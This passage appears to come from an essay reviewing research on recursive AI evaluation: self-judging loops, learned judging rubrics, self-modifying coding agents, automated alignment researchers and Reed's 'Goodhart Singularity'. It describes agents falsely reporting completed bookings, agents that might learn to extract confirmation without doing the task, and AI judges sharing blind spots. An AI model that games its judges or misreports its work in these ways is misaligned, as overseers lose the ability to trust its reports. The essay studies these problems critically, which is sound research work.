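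An external evaluator does not always give better results than self-judging. When Wu and colleagues used a separate, larger reward model with 34 billion parameters to choose the training answers, the trained model scored 24.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 after the first round, compared with 27.9 per cent for the self-judging model. They suspect that the reward model was also biased towards long answers. Researchers who already knew about this bias added the length correction, which the training loop would not have produced by itself.

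### Rubrics learned from real outcomes

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) studied whether contact with real outcomes makes an AI judge harder to fool. They used τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines. After each conversation, a program checks the database to see whether the agent did what the customer wanted. The judge sees only the transcript, in which an agent may confidently report a booking that never went through.

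For an ordinary judge, a person writes the *rubric*, or list of marking criteria. Quinn and colleagues started from such a rubric and tested it on transcripts with known outcomes. They gave a language model the cases the judge had got wrong and asked it to rewrite the rubric. After several rewrites, they kept the version that agreed best with the database on a separate set of cases. The finished judge works without the database, which is an independent check only while the rubric is being written.

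Of the 52 failed conversations in the final test, the ordinary judge wrongly passed nine (17.3 per cent) and the judge with the learned rubric wrongly passed six (11.5 per cent). That is a third fewer, though the paper describes it as about half as many. A judge given the ordinary rubric and four labelled examples wrongly passed 17 (32.7 per cent). Both alternatives to the ordinary judge had access to some real outcomes, so such access does not automatically help.

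The evidence for the learned rubric is thin, because the whole improvement comes from three conversations. Quinn and colleagues report that the difference in overall agreement with the database is not statistically significant (p = 0.248), and present the lower rate of false passes as the more important result. But the same three conversations account for both differences, so the lower rate of false passes is just as uncertain. The ordinary judge passed eleven conversations, nine of them wrongly. Overruling three of those eleven verdicts at random would have removed only false passes 51 per cent of the time.

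Selecting the rubric also probably introduced an optimiser's curse. The winning rubric agreed with the database on 20 of the 26 conversations used to choose it, compared with 17 for the original, a gain of 11.5 percentage points. On fresh conversations the gain was 4.8 points.

The rate of false passes would also be unsafe as the only meta-metric, because a judge that failed every conversation would have no false passes. Such a judge would also be 83.9 per cent accurate, compared with 77.4 per cent for the learned rubric. Each judge recognised only two of the ten successful conversations. On a second benchmark, which simulates online shopping, the learned rubric reduced false passes only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

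Quinn and colleagues relate their result to Goodhart's law, but nobody optimised an agent against either judge. The most useful criterion in the learned rubric required explicit confirmation that the agent had completed the request. An agent trained against this rubric might learn to obtain the confirmation without completing the request.

### Agents chosen for their descendants

An AI system is harder to judge when it will build its own successor. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a theoretical ideal, a program that can rewrite any part of itself but does so only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are rarely feasible, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests. A coding agent edits its own code, and a benchmark scores the new version. The paper treats a higher score as evidence that the agent will also be better at improving itself, because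 self-improvement is also a coding task.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. Repeated self-modification produces a family tree of agents. For each agent, they compared the score that guided the search with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin method, the correlation was 0.29 on problems from SWE-bench Verified and 0.38 on Polyglot, another coding benchmark. For a second method, SICA, it was 0.44 and 0.27. An agent's own score is therefore a weak meta-metric for choosing parents.

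Their alternative pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants found so far, a group they call a *clade*, after the biological term. This estimate correlated with the quality of later descendants at 0.78 and 0.63. To keep the comparison fair, they left out the results most closely tied to the outcome. In the bell-curve model, the top-scoring of 100 agents would have descendants 0.7 standard deviations above average at a correlation of 0.29, and 2.0 at 0.78. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weights, the clade estimate has a smaller advantage on SWE-bench Verified, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.41 for the Darwin method and 0.44 for SICA.

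All three methods started from an agent that solved 40 per cent of 60 problems. With a budget of 800 evaluations, the clade method found an agent that solved 56.7 per cent, and the Darwin method found one that solved 53.3 per cent. SICA reached 50.0 per cent but ran into repeated errors after 360 evaluations. The clade method's agent solved only two more problems than the Darwin method's, but the clade method needed less than half the computing time.

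The clade estimate consists entirely of benchmark results, so it improves the choice of parents but doesn't correct flaws in the benchmark. Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that, in their setting, knowing a clade's exact potential would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that performance on the evaluation tasks is all that matters about an agent, so it doesn't cover criterion error, such as the faulty tests and leaked answers that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

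Results on other problems suggest that much of the improvement was real. In a longer run on all 500 problems, the best agent's score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On 207 problems from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the same agent scored 40.1 per cent and its original ancestor 34.8. This gain of 5.3 points, or about eleven problems, compares with 8.2 points on the 500 problems. However, both benchmarks use automated tests to check software repairs, so a fault common to such tests would affect both.

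### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems have also started to do alignment research, which aims to make other models behave better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and used the resulting score to plan its next attempt.

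The score combined between three and five benchmarks. If the untrained model scores b on a benchmark and the trained one scores s, with 1 as the maximum, training has closed a fraction

$$c = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

of the gap. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 per cent. This makes it harder to win by exploiting the faults of a single benchmark. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

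To test transfer, they used a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it for all ten problems. For each problem, they then chose whichever of the leading methods did best on this benchmark and applied it to models up to 4.7 times larger, where the gains persisted. They also audited the models with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios, talks to the model for several turns and passes the transcript to an AI judge. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every problem and conversation length.

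These results are evidence against a simple Goodhart effect, in which the agents would have raised only their own score. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so the audits are independent of the benchmarks but not of the model family that did the research. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that all their evaluations are only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment.

Instruction-following, which the score did not measure, fell for all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability, which they measured with tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, but the samples were so small that a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could escape rejection. In the model that Neth examines, optimisation pushes whatever the proxy omits towards its lower limit. Something similar may have happened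 here, with the rejection rule setting the limit.

The benchmark score and the audits also gave different results in an extra experiment, in which Chen and colleagues repeated the search for two problems but allowed only methods that an AI judge considered novel. For sycophancy, the novel method scored higher on the benchmark than the method from the original search but did worse in the audits. For power-seeking, the two methods scored about the same on the benchmark, but the novel one did much better in the audits. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the score can rank methods wrongly even when every method improves on the untrained model.

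In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65 per cent on Petri's measure of alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But the training data was optimised for the Petri score itself, so the audits no longer provided the outside check they had provided for the small models.

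### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 human ideas for seven of the ten problems. The ideas came from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven problems, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea both passed the ability tests and scored above zero.

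The human researchers could not see a score and try again, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that the automated result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the winner would still appear about 2.6 standard deviations of noise better than it was. With around four equally good human ideas per problem, the best would appear only about 1.0 standard deviation better, and the bias would be smaller still because each human score came from three training runs. The results on the hidden benchmark avoid this bias, but they compare the automated methods with untrained models, not with human ideas.

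Across 30 runs of each kind, agents given a human idea to start from did about as well as agents that chose their own. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should build the benchmarks and leave the search to agents. They paid human researchers $150 an hour, while the agents cost about $4. The drug-discovery results support this division of labour, since modestly improving a test's validity often helped more than having ten times as many candidates.

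### Reed's "Goodhart Singularity"

If agents can improve models this cheaply, automated research might soon lead to systems that surpass people at everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that it will not, because an isolated data centre would run out of reliable feedback. The argument has three premises:

1. AI systems become good at the tasks they practise, and skill at AI research will not turn into skill at curing diseases or running companies.
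2. For most tasks, AI companies have plenty of text about the task but no record of people doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.
3. Simulation cannot fill the gap. Developers could not tell whether simulated practice was improving real skill, and some information, such as what buyers will choose, does not exist until a market produces it.

Research without outside contact would then produce systems that only appear to approach superintelligence, because their gains on tests would not carry over to the real world. Reed calls the second premise partly a guess and the claim about markets speculative.

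We can state the core of the argument with the data-processing inequality. Let S be everything the data centre contains when its doors close, and M anything it produces later. If M can depend on the goal G only through S, then

$$I(G; M) \le I(G; S).$$

This application extends the inequality and is not Reed's own formulation. It shows that the strength of the argument depends on how much S already reveals about G, which varies greatly between fields.

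### Fields with cheap checking

In formal proof, S contains all the information that matters. A proof is valid if every step follows from the axioms and rules, and a proof checker can establish this without outside information. Only computation limits how well an isolated system can learn to prove things. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which used a proof checker as its source of reward, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Chess is similar, and AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself.

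These successes show that machine learning does not always need fresh feedback from the world, but they do not refute Reed's conclusion, which concerns general superintelligence. A proof checker verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matters or expresses what a mathematician meant. AlphaProof learned largely from problems that people had written, which fits Reed's view that progress requires a source of problems as well as a way to check answers.

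Software falls in between. Tests are easy to run, but people who maintain a program also care whether a fix is readable and fits the rest of the code. Reed cites a finding that maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench fixes that automated graders accept. This single figure shows a gap between proxy and goal, but not whether the gap widens under optimisation. Suppose the share of fixes that pass the tests rises from 40 to 60 per cent. If maintainers reject half of the passing fixes throughout, the share of usable fixes still rises from 20 to 30 per cent. For the share of usable fixes not to rise at all, the proportion of passing fixes that maintainers accept would have to fall from a half to a third.

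### Practice, data and simulation

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 partly support the first premise. The agents' alignment methods transferred to new benchmarks and larger models, and the coding agent solved problems it had not practised on. But each transfer stayed within one kind of task, so they don't show that better AI research would produce better doctors. The failure to generalise from a single benchmark also suggests variety of feedback matters.

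The second premise conflates training data with evaluation data. About three quarters of the methods the automated researchers proposed trained a model partly on its own outputs, and none could copy answers from a stronger model. Training data was therefore easy to produce. Benchmarks were scarce, and they contained labels and scenarios from outside the search. An isolated laboratory could produce much more training data but would have to make its existing benchmarks last.

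A benchmark may last longer than Reed's argument suggests. With 200 test items and a score near 50 per cent, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. Russo and Zou's bound implies that choosing the best of 150 methods fixed in advance exaggerates the winner's score by at most about 11 points on average. Increasing the number of methods to a million raises the bound to only about 19 points, and also increasing the number of items to 20,000 lowers it to about 1.9. The exaggeration can be larger when researchers design each method in response to earlier scores, as these agents did. The bound also covers only test noise, not criterion error.

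In a small experiment relevant to isolation, Chen and colleagues detected no loss when they removed the agents' internet access during the search for a sycophancy fix. When they removed the initial literature survey, the fraction of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. This suggests that stored knowledge from outside was valuable and that fresh access added little. But they ran each condition only once, and the benchmarks supplied outside judgements throughout.

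The third premise is the hardest to test with current evidence. Petri's invented conversations are a form of simulation, and Chen and colleagues found that audit results generally improved as benchmark scores rose. That is encouraging for behaviour that a language model can recognise in a transcript, but we can infer little from it about Reed's example of choosing which of several drone designs would contribute most to Ukraine's war effort, which depends on facts that no transcript contains. A market is even harder to simulate if buyers form their preferences only when they see the product.

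Even there, a low limit on information would not stop research at once. The self-judging model gained 14 points in its four rounds without any new human labels, so at the start it evidently contained knowledge that its outputs did not reflect. Nobody has measured how much such unused knowledge a modern data centre contains. Without that figure, Reed's argument gives a reason to expect progress to slow in some fields, but it doesn't show when.

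### Conditions the experiments leave open

The self-judging loop meets the test for recursion most fully, because its evaluator learned from its own earlier judgements. The later systems improve more impressively but are less recursive. The coding agents and the automated researchers changed many times while their benchmarks stayed fixed, so the one-level theory of optimising a fixed proxy explains most of their results. This would change if a developer used the newly trained model as the judge in the next round of audits.

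The condition from performative prediction would determine whether such a loop converges, but applying it requires an estimate of how strongly the next round's data respond to a change in the evaluator, and none of these experiments provides one. In the self-judging experiment, the bias grew in the only round for which the team reports it, and one round is too few to tell where the process would have ended.

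The distribution of the errors is also unknown. If a serious fault occurs in about one conversation in a thousand, a 200-item benchmark has an 82 per cent chance of containing no example of it. Chen and colleagues list rare failures among the main obstacles to automated alignment work, because an agent cannot reduce failures that never appear in its benchmarks.

Nobody has measured whether the errors at different levels are in the same direction. In the automated research, models from the Claude family proposed the methods, reviewed the code, invented the audit scenarios and judged the transcripts. Like Demski's evaluators, these models can catch one another's mistakes only where their blind spots differ. To test for shared blind spots, developers could ask people to label a random sample of the transcripts without seeing the AI judge's verdicts, then check whether the judge's mistakes favour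 the methods that the search selected.
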